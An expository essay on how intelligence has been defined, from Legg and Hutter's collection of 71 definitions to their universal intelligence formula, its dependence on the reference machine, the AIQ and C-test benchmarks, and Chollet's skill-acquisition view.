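# Definitions of intelligence, and how they affect the measurement and forecasting of machine capability

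## Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions, and what it shows

Intelligence is a general name for mental abilities such as learning, reasoning, solving problems and adapting to new situations. Psychologists have tried to define it more exactly for over a century without settling on a definition, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem. John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the proposal for a 1956 workshop, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the proposal did not try to define it. The lack of a definition does little harm in everyday talk about people, but it causes trouble with machines, because two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether it is intelligent. If one judges the system by its results and the other won't call anything intelligent that cannot learn, has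 no body or has no purposes of its own, further tests of the system will not settle their disagreement.

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in the winter of 2024–25 for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. More than 80% of the respondents chose generalization, adaptability and reasoning as criteria of intelligence, with no significant difference between fields or career stages. They disagreed about whether the large language models of the time, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, were intelligent. About 56% of students said yes, while about 77% of senior researchers said no. More respondents considered ants intelligent than considered language models intelligent. Some of the disagreement is factual, since a little over half of the respondents thought the models lacked those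 three abilities. It is hard to tell how much, because, as Højer and colleagues concede, two people who both chose "reasoning" may have meant different things by it.

The problem extends to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine about as capable as people across a broad range of mental tasks. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, found that AI practitioners hold very different views of AGI, while large companies and governments make decisions based on what they think it will bring. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, records a dispute over whether general intelligence requires autonomy and a body. This dispute is about what the word means, so a new chatbot will not settle it. One contributor suggests that people ask for a body because they think a general intelligence must adapt to feedback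 from its surroundings.

### Definition, measure, threshold, resolution criterion

A *definition* identifies a property, and a *measure* assigns a number to it. In AI, the measure is usually a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A *threshold* is the level at which a label such as AGI applies. A *resolution criterion* is the rule for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. A bet that a child will grow up tall needs all four. The property is height, the measure is a reading from a tape, the threshold might be 190 centimeters, and the resolution criterion specifies when to take the reading and whether shoes stay on.

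People who forecast AI often leave the last part vague. The survey behind *Future progress in artificial intelligence* asked experts when a "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This definition gives a property (competence at jobs) and something close to a threshold, but no rule for deciding whether a machine has reached it. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. The paper itself says the question should have specified what "most" meant, and whether it referred to most professions or to the professions that most working people do. Two experts who agreed about the technology could therefore have named years a decade apart.

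### The collection

In June 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers at the Swiss institute IDSIA, published *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the largest such collection they knew of. It contains 71 definitions: 18 collective ones (from dictionaries, encyclopedias and group statements), 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter had a stake in the subject because they had already developed their own formal definition, which they call universal intelligence. They thought that many of the informal definitions, "suitably interpreted", meant the same thing in different words.

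Psychologists had surveyed expert views of intelligence at least twice before. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* printed the views of fourteen leading investigators, and in 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman collected those of twenty-four experts in a book. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, found that learning and adapting were prominent both times, and that metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself, received new emphasis in 1986. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, however, suggest that expert views may have grown farther apart between the two surveys. The framework for sorting the twenty-four answers of 1986 had fifty-five categories or combinations of categories.

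Several of the 1921 answers reappear in Legg and Hutter's list, each shortened to about a line. The definitions in the list fall into groups, though many belong to more than one. Some equate intelligence with adaptation. The World Book Encyclopedia defines it as "the ability to adapt to the environment", and the psychologist Rudolf Pintner defined it as adapting adequately to "relatively new situations in life". Others equate it with learning: "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience" (W. F. Dearborn), "the capacity to acquire capacity" (H. Woodrow), and "getting better over time" (the AI researcher Roger Schank).

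Animals can adapt with little learning, as S. S. Colvin recognized in his 1921 contribution, *Intelligence and Its Measurement*. Ants, bees and wasps adapt to their surroundings almost entirely by instinct. Colvin did not want to call that intelligence, so he preferred to define intelligence as the capacity to learn. Defining it as adaptation also requires someone to decide what counts as doing well. Legg and Hutter remark elsewhere that if the measure were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

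AI researchers tend to define intelligence in terms of problems and goals. Marvin Minsky defines it as "the ability to solve hard problems". Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum define it as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense space of possibilities. For John McCarthy, it is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Ray Kurzweil adds that an intelligent agent makes the best use of limited resources, including time. Pei Wang goes further and makes scarcity central, defining intelligence as adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources.

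The psychologist Howard Gardner defines an intelligence as the ability to solve problems or create products that one or more cultures value. Under this definition, what counts as intelligence depends on the culture, and there is evidence that people's ideas of intelligence also differ between cultures. Sternberg and Kaufman report that *ngware*, the word for intelligence in Zimbabwe, means being prudent and cautious, particularly in social relationships, and that Chewa adults in Zambia look for cooperativeness and obedience when judging intelligence.

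In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". He offered this as a narrow starting point, to serve until observation allowed a wider definition. Sternberg and Kaufman call it empty and circular, which it is as a final definition. But Boring based it on observations: people who repeat a test score about the same, people who do well on one test tend to do well on another, and children improve with age while roughly keeping their rank. The tests were measuring something stable, which Boring proposed to study under the name "intelligence", though he would have preferred a technical term.

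Boring, in effect, let a measure stand in for a definition. Lewis Terman (1921) had warned against this two years earlier in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, arguing that no existing scale could capture the ability to deal with every kind of material at every level. Legg and Hutter (2007) add an analogy in *Universal Intelligence*, the longer paper that sets out their own definition. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain battery of tests, somebody could construct a sequence with a perfectly regular pattern that passes them all, and it would be random by definition. A machine could meet Boring's definition in the same way. It might consist only of routines for the usual types of IQ question, earn a respectable score, and be almost useless at anything else. Psychologists can assume that the people they test are not built like that.

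### From seventy-one definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter scan their list for recurring features and report three. Intelligence is a property that an individual agent has as it interacts with an environment. It has to do with the agent's ability to succeed, or profit, with respect to some goal. And it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. An agent here is anything that acts on what it perceives, and its environment is whatever it acts in and receives perceptions and rewards from. A rat in a maze qualifies, and so does a program playing chess. Putting the three together they arrive at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." (In spite of the verb, this is a definition. The measure is the equation they derive from it.)

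*Universal Intelligence* explains the reasoning in more detail, starting from ten definitions of human intelligence. The definitions refer to adjusting, adapting and dealing effectively, which implies an environment outside the individual. References to success or profit imply a goal, although the definitions don't specify which one. The emphasis on learning and experience implies that the individual doesn't know everything about its surroundings beforehand, so the definition has to cover a range of environments rather than a single familiar one.

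In the same paper, Legg and Hutter then try to show that entries that look different also fit their definition. A statement by 52 experts, for example, lists the abilities to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, comprehend complex ideas and learn quickly. Legg and Hutter answer that these abilities cause intelligence, since an agent that lacked any of them would reach its goals in fewer environments. Unlike a list of human abilities, their definition leaves room for a machine that succeeds through abilities no human has. This seems to me its best feature, at least for engineers.

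Legg and Hutter write that it is hard to argue that any definition is objectively the correct one, though some are more concise, precise and general than others. The encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Intelligence Testing* also finds the older definitions compatible, treating the differing emphases of 1921 (learning, abstract thinking, judgment, perceiving relationships) as largely supplementing one another.

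*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact scientific one. Carnap held that no replacement is clearly right, only more or less satisfactory, and that it should be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful and simple. It can be less similar if it is fruitful enough. Zoologists' "fish", for example, excludes whales and dolphins, which the everyday word once covered, and nobody considers that a mistake. So the few of the 71 entries that don't fit Legg and Hutter's definition are no objection to it.

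### What the pooling sets aside

Carnap also gives an example that poses a problem for pooling definitions. Scholars of his day disagreed about the meaning of "probability", and he concluded that they were using the word for both the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and long-run relative frequency. He argued that no broader concept covers both. Chen himself thinks that a single definition of intelligence could combine accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it. But whether "intelligence" is more like "fish" or "probability" depends on how deep the disagreements in the list go. The three common features cannot settle that, because Legg and Hutter found them by looking for agreement.

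Legg and Hutter looked for common features in the ten definitions in *Universal Intelligence*, which they thought took "a similar perspective", and this made agreement easier to find. In the full list, the emphasis differs between groups more than the three features suggest. The word "goal" occurs in nine of the eighteen entries from AI researchers (including Legg and Hutter's own), two of the thirty-five from psychologists and none of the eighteen collective ones. Forms of "learn" occur in twelve collective entries, five from psychologists and two from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter reply that their definition implies learning, since an agent that could not learn would fail in most unfamiliar environments. That is fair, but it makes learning a means to success, whereas Woodrow and Colvin treated learning as intelligence itself.

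Later researchers have not agreed to define intelligence by goals either. In Højer and colleagues' survey, only 55% of respondents chose goal achievement as a criterion. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) accepts that Legg and Hutter's definition captures goal-directed decision-making well, but bases its own definition on analogy. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures a capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without specifying any goals.

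Three disagreements in the list go deeper than emphasis.

One is between ability and acquired knowledge. V. A. C. Henmon's entry reads "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Legg and Hutter ask whether a library is then intelligent, and answer that knowledge counts only so far as an agent can use it. Woodrow's entry leads them to a harder question, whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns faster but the adult makes fewer mistakes. Psychologists call these two aspects fluid and crystallized intelligence, and Legg and Hutter say the distinction captures two distinct notions of intelligence. They conclude that intelligence must be adapting as quickly as the problem allows, because dealing with a hard problem at once depends on experience, and solving it eventually may take no more than trying everything.

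With people, a tester can often avoid this choice. Colvin explained that vocabulary and arithmetic questions show what a child has learned, and if all the children have had the same chance to learn, those who know more must be the better learners. He called this the fundamental assumption of all mental testing. It fails for machines because a language model and a schoolchild have not had the same schooling, and neither have two language models from different companies. What they know is therefore poor evidence of how well they learn.

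A second disagreement is over whether intelligence is one ability or several. Arthur Jensen's entry calls it "a general factor that runs through all types of performance", while Anne Anastasi's calls it a composite of several functions. E. L. Thorndike, whose 1921 contribution is missing from the collection, defined intellect as "the power of good responses", with truth or fact as the standard of goodness, and insisted that this power comes in varieties. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, he pointed out that the child who is best of a thousand at mental multiplication will not be the best at verbal puzzles. Colvin, one of Legg and Hutter's ten, also rejects a single unitary factor and describes general intelligence as an average of many. He does so in the pages they quote from, but their one-line extract does not show it. Legg and Hutter's own definition is compatible with both views,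 because an average over many environments produces a single number whether or not there is a single ability behind it.

The third disagreement is over whether intelligence depends only on performance or also on how few resources a system uses. Legg and Hutter take the first view, saying that adding resource limits to the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible machine faces such limits, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If some new kind of computing removed them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting, enormously capable machines were intelligent. People also don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. A rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

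This argument works well against anyone who wants to rank agents by efficiency, but less well against Wang. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) calls the existing working definitions "not equivalent and even incompatible", and his own definition makes scarcity a condition for intelligence. By his wording, an agent that already had all the knowledge and computing power it needed would have no use for intelligence. The agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure is a theoretical one that no real computer could run, so their ideal case falls outside Wang's definition. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, which would narrow the gap in practice. In principle, people would still have to choose between the definitions, and in this respect "intelligence" looks most like "probability",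 which also has competing interpretations.

### Three systems, four definitions

The comparison below ranks three imaginary machines, at the moment they are switched on, under four entries from the collection. The first is a chess engine that beats every human player and does nothing else. The second is a vast, unchanging store of answers to questions on every subject people have written about, and it returns a blank for any question outside the store. The third knows nothing when its owner switches it on, not even a language, but it picks up new patterns faster than any person.

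| Definition | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Fast learner | Answer store | Chess engine |
| Woodrow: the capacity to acquire capacity | Fast learner | Answer store and chess engine tie | |
| Lenat and Feigenbaum: quickly finding solutions in an immense search space | Chess engine | Answer store | Fast learner |
| Boring: what the tests test | Answer store | Chess engine and fast learner tie | |

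Legg and Hutter supply part of the first row themselves. They rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very crude learner that only keeps statistics on which actions have been rewarded, because the crude learner has some success in a great many environments and Deep Blue in only one. The store's second place is less certain, because it can answer questions in many fields but cannot learn even the simplest new regularity. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human in conversation by using a gigantic look-up table. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine intelligent if the table were big enough to bring success across a wide range of environments, but this store is not big enough to meet that condition.

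The learner ranks first under Woodrow's definition because it is the only one of the three that acquires anything. The engine ranks first under Lenat and Feigenbaum's because it finds a strong move among an astronomical number of continuations. Other people did the searching for the store, and the learner has not begun to search. Under Boring's definition, with an ordinary written IQ test, the store ranks first because it has the vocabulary and general knowledge, while the other two cannot read the questions.

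Each machine comes first at least once, even though the four judges could agree on every fact about all three. After a month of chess the learner might overtake the engine, and after a month of schooling it might beat the store on an IQ test, but its place in Woodrow's row would not change.

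## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

The first row of that table is supported only by argument. Legg and Hutter wanted a number for each agent, so they turned their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments into a one-line equation for a quantity they called universal intelligence. Most of the problems with the equation come from one term, the weight given to each environment.

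### The formula

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, somebody tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the agent does best by always guessing one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess.

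Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester, like an animal trainer, cannot assume the agent understands instructions. The agent always pursues reward, but what earns it differs between environments, so one simple signal can represent any goal.

They write π for the agent (or, more exactly, for its policy, the rule by which it picks actions) and μ for an environment. The agent's universal intelligence is then

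Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. To find the score, one would take each environment in turn, work out the total reward the agent can expect there, multiply it by a weight that shrinks as the environment gets more complex, and add up the results.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward, and which agent has the higher total can depend on how long the interaction lasts. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then the choice of rate decides which agent wins. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the interaction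 lasts. Each environment then has its own trade-off between early and late rewards, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

An environment is computable if a program could generate its behavior, including any random behavior. Legg and Hutter consider only computable environments because no computer could run a test in the others, and because most of the others would have no structure for an agent to learn. They add that a computer could simulate every law of standard physics, so their definition loses little by this restriction.

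K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed computer called the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has very high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity 3 has a weight of 1/8 and one of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024.

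There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An IQ test may ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent in an unfamiliar environment must likewise choose among explanations that fit what it has seen, and the weights ensure that choosing the simplest one works well on average.

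Intelligent behavior doesn't have to succeed every time. Someone who has accepted a free ten-dollar note twelve times is right to accept the thirteenth, even if the giver has secretly decided to shoot anyone who takes that one.

Complexity here also differs from difficulty. An environment with very elaborate workings might give the full reward whatever the agent does, which would make it complex but easy.

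### What the score covers

The formula applies to anything that can receive signals and act on them, such as a fly, a chess program or a person pressing buttons, and it doesn't use human performance as a standard. An IQ score, by contrast, compares a person with a population. Legg and Hutter point out that a population of machines would be a poor basis for comparison because new technology keeps changing it.

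They check the formula on a series of toy agents. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. The crude learner that outranks Deep Blue ranks higher, followed in ascending order by a version that remembers the last two rounds and one that also plans two steps ahead. An example with a playground slide shows the benefit of planning. Resting at the bottom of the slide gives a small reward each round, while climbing gives nothing at first and a much larger reward on the way down. Agents that look only one step ahead stay at the bottom, except when they occasionally climb at random.

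Legg and Hutter do not know how a human would score. They suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialized for handling information from human senses.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the maximum score because Legg and Hutter derived the formula from the theory of AIXI. In every round, AIXI considers all the computable environments it might be in, given what has happened so far, and weights each by its simplicity. It then picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, since no program can work out K for every case. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states more generally that an agent has the maximum score exactly when it acts optimally given the chosen weights as its starting beliefs. Perfect intelligence in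 this sense therefore depends on the choice of starting beliefs.

The score doesn't depend on how much computation an agent uses or how it works internally, so a big enough look-up table like Block's could score highly. It does depend on how fast the agent learns, because a slow learner misses rewards. Many researchers would rather take resources into account. Chen cites a 2018 survey by Monett and Lewis in which experts rated nine definitions. Wang's, which makes scarce resources central, had the most support, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing.

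### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. A chess environment would be very simple in a language with a built-in command for chess. The standard answer is a theorem that limits this dependence. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translator program, so changing the reference machine adds at most the translator's length to K. This is good enough for measuring the complexity of long strings, but K is an exponent in the formula for universal intelligence, so a difference of ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this can change the ranking of agents.

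Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in one environment and 0.2 in another, and agent B does the reverse. On one reference machine, the environments have complexities of 3 and 5, so their weights are 0.125 and 0.03125, and A scores higher overall. On another machine the complexities are swapped, so B scores higher.

| | First machine (complexities 3 and 5) | Second machine (complexities 5 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
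| Agent A | 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.2 = 0.119 | 0.03125 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.053 |
| Agent B | 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.03125 × 0.9 = 0.053 | 0.03125 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.119 |

A looks more than twice as intelligent as B on the first machine and less than half as intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed. An average with equal weights gives both agents 0.55.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such reversals can affect any agent, including AIXI, and not only closely matched agents. Suppose AIXI is built for one reference machine, and consider an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. This environment is computable, so some reference machine gives it 99.9% of the total weight. Scored on that machine, AIXI gets at most 0.001, and every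 agent that starts differently gets at least 0.999. They also proved that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable choice of reference machine.

Leike and Hutter apply the same method to AIXI's own beliefs. They construct a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting beliefs under which any departure from some routine very probably leads to zero reward forever. As long as the routine gives a modest reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never learns that the belief is false. When predicting bits, AIXI could be held to one correct answer in three, which is worse than tossing a coin. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the reference machine.

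Ranking agents by intelligence requires choosing how to weight the environments. A cautious rule without weights would call A more intelligent than B only if A did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that, over all computable environments, no agent beats another by this rule, because each agent has "buddy environments" that reward its own choices and punish different ones.

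The bad machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. Markus Müller tried to identify one in 2010 from how easily machines imitate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. This is plausible, but nobody has proved it, and the only way to find out how real agents fare is to test them.

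### The AIQ test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built such a test and called its result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They avoid computing K by generating environments as random programs. Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and they added a ninth for random behavior. Picking symbols at random produces short programs more often than long ones, in the proportions set by the weights. The agent's score is its average reward across the sampled environments.

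The original formula allows an environment unlimited computing time. Legg and Veness limited each program to 1,000 steps per round and discarded the roughly 10% that took longer. Rewards ran from −100 to +100, and one random bit in each program decided whether to reverse their sign, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

Most of the agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. Apart from an agent that acted at random, the simplest tracked the average reward of each action and ignored everything else it observed. Three others used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. The most advanced was MC-AIXI, a simplified AIXI that a computer can run. In trials of 100,000 rounds, scores rose in that order, from the random agent to MC-AIXI. In shorter trials, all the scores fell and the other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost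 its lead because it needs time to learn a complicated model of its surroundings. Legg and Hutter had built the question of patience into the environments, but in these trials it depended on the chosen length of the test.

Legg and Veness also varied the reference machine. They tried 2, 10 and 20 tape symbols instead of 5, swapped the order in which the machine outputs observations and rewards, and raised the limit on computing time. The results stayed qualitatively the same. These are small changes to one machine, though, and they say they tried no other. They find it somewhat reassuring that the first one they picked worked.

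"Worked" here means that the ranking matched the researchers' expectations. This is a reasonable sanity check, since a test that put the random agent first would be worthless. It is less helpful where people's expectations conflict, as they do over whether language models are intelligent.

Legg and Veness also describe how letting agents practice on sample environments before the test could reduce the problem of choosing a reference machine. A very powerful agent such as AIXI would then score well whichever machine is chosen, because it can learn what kind of environments to expect. They accept that the choice remains important for more limited agents, which include every agent that anyone can build.

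### Do simple environments decide everything?

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, raises an objection that would apply even if everyone agreed on a reference machine. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but he says the rest determine an agent's score almost completely. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text. A program that short seems unable to describe a hospital ward, a courtroom, or even the rules of chess on a machine that did not have them built in.

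This must be partly right, because the weights of all environments add up to no more than 1, so beyond some level of complexity the remaining environments hardly matter, even taken together. It is less certain that this level is as low as 100 bits, because there are a great many environments above it, even though each has a tiny weight. Legg and Veness examined 200,000 of their random programs and found that almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more, which is more than 60 bits. Many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them once programs reached 30 symbols. Complex environments therefore count for more than Alexander's figure suggests, although their random complexity has little in common with the complexity of a hospital ward.

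People usually want a machine to succeed in the particular world they live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth do better here than AIXI would, and that nobody should want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. Google's driving system would outperform AIXI on the road but do worse in environments unrelated to driving. A defender of the formula can accept this and reply that the driving system is skilled at one thing, while intelligence is broader. But this reply assumes that simple, abstract environments are the right place to look for breadth, which some critics deny. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

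Legg and Veness suggest a compromise in which the reference machine resembles the real world. It might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, and ideally each challenge would be as likely in the test as it is in life. They did not attempt this because such a machine would be far harder to build. Using one would also sacrifice part of the original aim, since a score based on life on Earth favors agents suited to Earth.

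Alexander drops the numerical weights. He treats each environment as a voter in an election between two agents, with its vote going to the agent that earned more reward in it. He ignores the margin because an environment's rewards can be multiplied by a constant without changing anything else about it. Winning by 10,000 therefore counts the same as winning by 0.00001.

He uses voting theory to count infinitely many votes. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with finitely many voters and three or more options, any method that meets a few reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters, some methods meet the conditions without a dictator. Each corresponds to a *free ultrafilter*, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of voters form a winning bloc. Such a method lets him prove general facts about intelligence. For example, suppose a team of two agents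 acts as one of them when the first observation is even and as the other when it is odd. Replacing both members with more intelligent agents then always produces a more intelligent team.

Alexander says that these comparisons are of no use for ranking actual systems, because they rely on free ultrafilters. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can ever exhibit one. Different ultrafilters also give different rankings, which he considers an advantage because it leaves room for different types of intelligence. But this replaces the arbitrary choice in Legg and Hutter's formula with an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter. He also finds that the formula involves an unstated choice about risk. If environments can punish as well as reward, an agent that stops while it is ahead may rank above or below a bolder one, depending on how much risk the judge will accept.

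### Newer tests and definitions

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) chooses a language model as the reference machine because it already contains human culture. The test is based on the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and a colleague introduced in 1998. The C-test asks for the continuation of a sequence and grades each item by the complexity of the pattern behind it. In the new version, the "program" for a sequence is a phrase in plain English. For a list that begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia, the phrase might be "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". An item's difficulty depends on how improbable the phrase is, in bits, under a language model given the start of the sequence, and on the logarithm of the number of steps the model needs to carry out the phrase. Counting the steps makes this a variant of Levin complexity, which is related to Kolmogorov complexity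 but can be computed.

Every item must have only one defensible answer. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because the next letter could be c (one a, two b's, three c's) or d (one a, then two of each later letter). The test starts from a pattern and derives the sequence from it, so a fairly weak model can produce and check items that much stronger models cannot solve. Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the time a systematic search for the answer could take, so Hernández-Orallo regards the bits as a ratio scale, on which "twice as much" is meaningful.

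He gave the test to twelve language models, using a small model with 14 billion parameters as the reference machine. Success fell as calculated difficulty rose (a correlation of −0.79). The models' ability scores correlated at +0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. He estimates that the test can still supply certified items across a range of about 190 bits beyond GPT5Sol, the strongest model he tested.

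The sample of twelve models is small, but the result is encouraging for a test whose difficulty levels are calculated rather than taken from human scores. However, the test is not neutral between kinds of mind. A list of English monarchs is an easy item because the phrase that describes it is short and familiar, and an intelligence that had learned from other material would not find it easy. SuperARC, a rival test, mostly uses sequences of 0s and 1s to keep cultural knowledge out, but Hernández-Orallo reports that language models asked for the pattern there mostly answer with the equivalent of "print the sequence". His own test also shares a limitation with the original C-test, which Legg and Hutter criticized for testing only prediction, when success in the world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". The agent never has to explore or deal with the consequences of its actions.

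Other recent authors want to replace Legg and Hutter's definition. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more of them. A system that has seen drawings in the style of the Studio Ghibli films has this ability, to within some tolerance, if the chosen judges cannot tell its drawings from real ones. Ng objects to Legg and Hutter's definition because a program that generates images has no obvious environment, goal or reward. He treats their definition as one case of his own, in which the concept is behavior that earns the most reward.

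The complaint is not very strong, because the judges' verdict can always be made the reward. Legg and Veness say that practically any problem fits the framework, even writing an award-winning novel. Ng's definition also requires a choice like that of the reference machine, since somebody has to pick the concept and the judges. The definition is also very broad. Ng counts a species that produces successive generations of offspring as an expression of intelligence, and a photocopier would seem to do well if the concept were a given page.

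Chen objects that definitions based on reward or adaptation overrate greedy agents. In the marshmallow experiment, a child who waits gets more sweets, and people consider waiting the more intelligent choice. This objection applies to a measure that checks the reward after each step, but Legg and Hutter add up rewards over the whole interaction, so the child who waits scores higher. Chen also objects that an agent may succeed by luck. That can happen in a single environment, but such luck does not carry over to thousands of others. Finally, Chen finds the definition too broad, since tardigrades survive freezing and some viruses infect several species. Legg and Hutter's formula would give such organisms very low scores, which seems right because it has no threshold below which an agent counts as unintelligent.

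His remaining objection is harder to answer. Nobody can list every environment, so any test has to select some, which introduces bias. Random sampling, as in the AIQ test, removes the bias from hand-picking tasks but not the bias from the reference machine. Chen's own definition, which he calls the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, also still needs goals. Judging whether an agent has benefited from its predictions requires a standard of what is good for it, and that standard serves as a goal.

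### Comparing today's systems

Nobody can calculate the universal intelligence of a current AI system, and two laboratories that estimated it with different reference machines could disagree about which system is ahead and both be right. Even Legg and Hutter, who proposed the formula, do not use it to score models. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote, describes a continuum of machine intelligence with AIXI-style "Universal AI" as its endpoint. The report uses the formula to set the continuum's direction and upper limit, and tracks actual progress through growth in computing power and methods that combine the results of many benchmarks.

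The theory is more useful as a guide to building and interpreting benchmarks. Alexander proves that no single deterministic environment can measure intelligence, because for any agent that does well in it, there is another that ignores what it observes, replays the same actions from memory and earns the same reward. A benchmark with fixed, published questions is close to such an environment, since a model that has memorized the answers can match one that worked them out. The obvious remedy is to generate fresh tasks on demand, as the AIQ test and Hernández-Orallo's test both do.

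The two-agent example applies to any benchmark that reports an overall score. If one model is better at programming and another at medical questions, their ranking depends on how much each subject counts, and even a plain average reflects a choice to weight them equally. Calling one model twice as intelligent as the other doesn't mean much either, since different weights can change the ratio of their scores from two to one half.

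The result that no agent beats another everywhere is less limiting in practice, because it covers all computable environments, including those that exist only to punish a particular agent. On a finite list of tasks that people care about, one model may well score at least as high as another on every task and higher on some. It then ranks higher under any weights that give every task some importance, so no one has to agree on a reference machine first.

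## Intelligence as learning new skills efficiently

A model that beats another on every task in a list may simply have had more training on those tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that this undermines most comparisons between machines and people. Developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance by building in knowledge of it or supplying more training data. The resulting score is poor evidence of how the system would perform on other tasks.

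Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person but not in Deep Blue, for the same reason that Colvin's vocabulary questions suit schoolchildren and not machines. Chollet gives the more recent example of OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet also imagines a look-up table that responds to each new situation in a game as it would to the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited recorded play, such a table could master any video game but would be useless for other tasks.

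Chollet therefore locates intelligence in the process of acquiring skill, and treats skill as the product. If an engineer solves an IQ-test puzzle and writes a program that prints the solution, the intelligence involved is the engineer's. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it turns its priors (what it knew at the start) and its experience into skill at tasks it had no preparation for. This is close to Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity", except that Chollet also considers how much prior knowledge and experience the system needs to acquire a skill.

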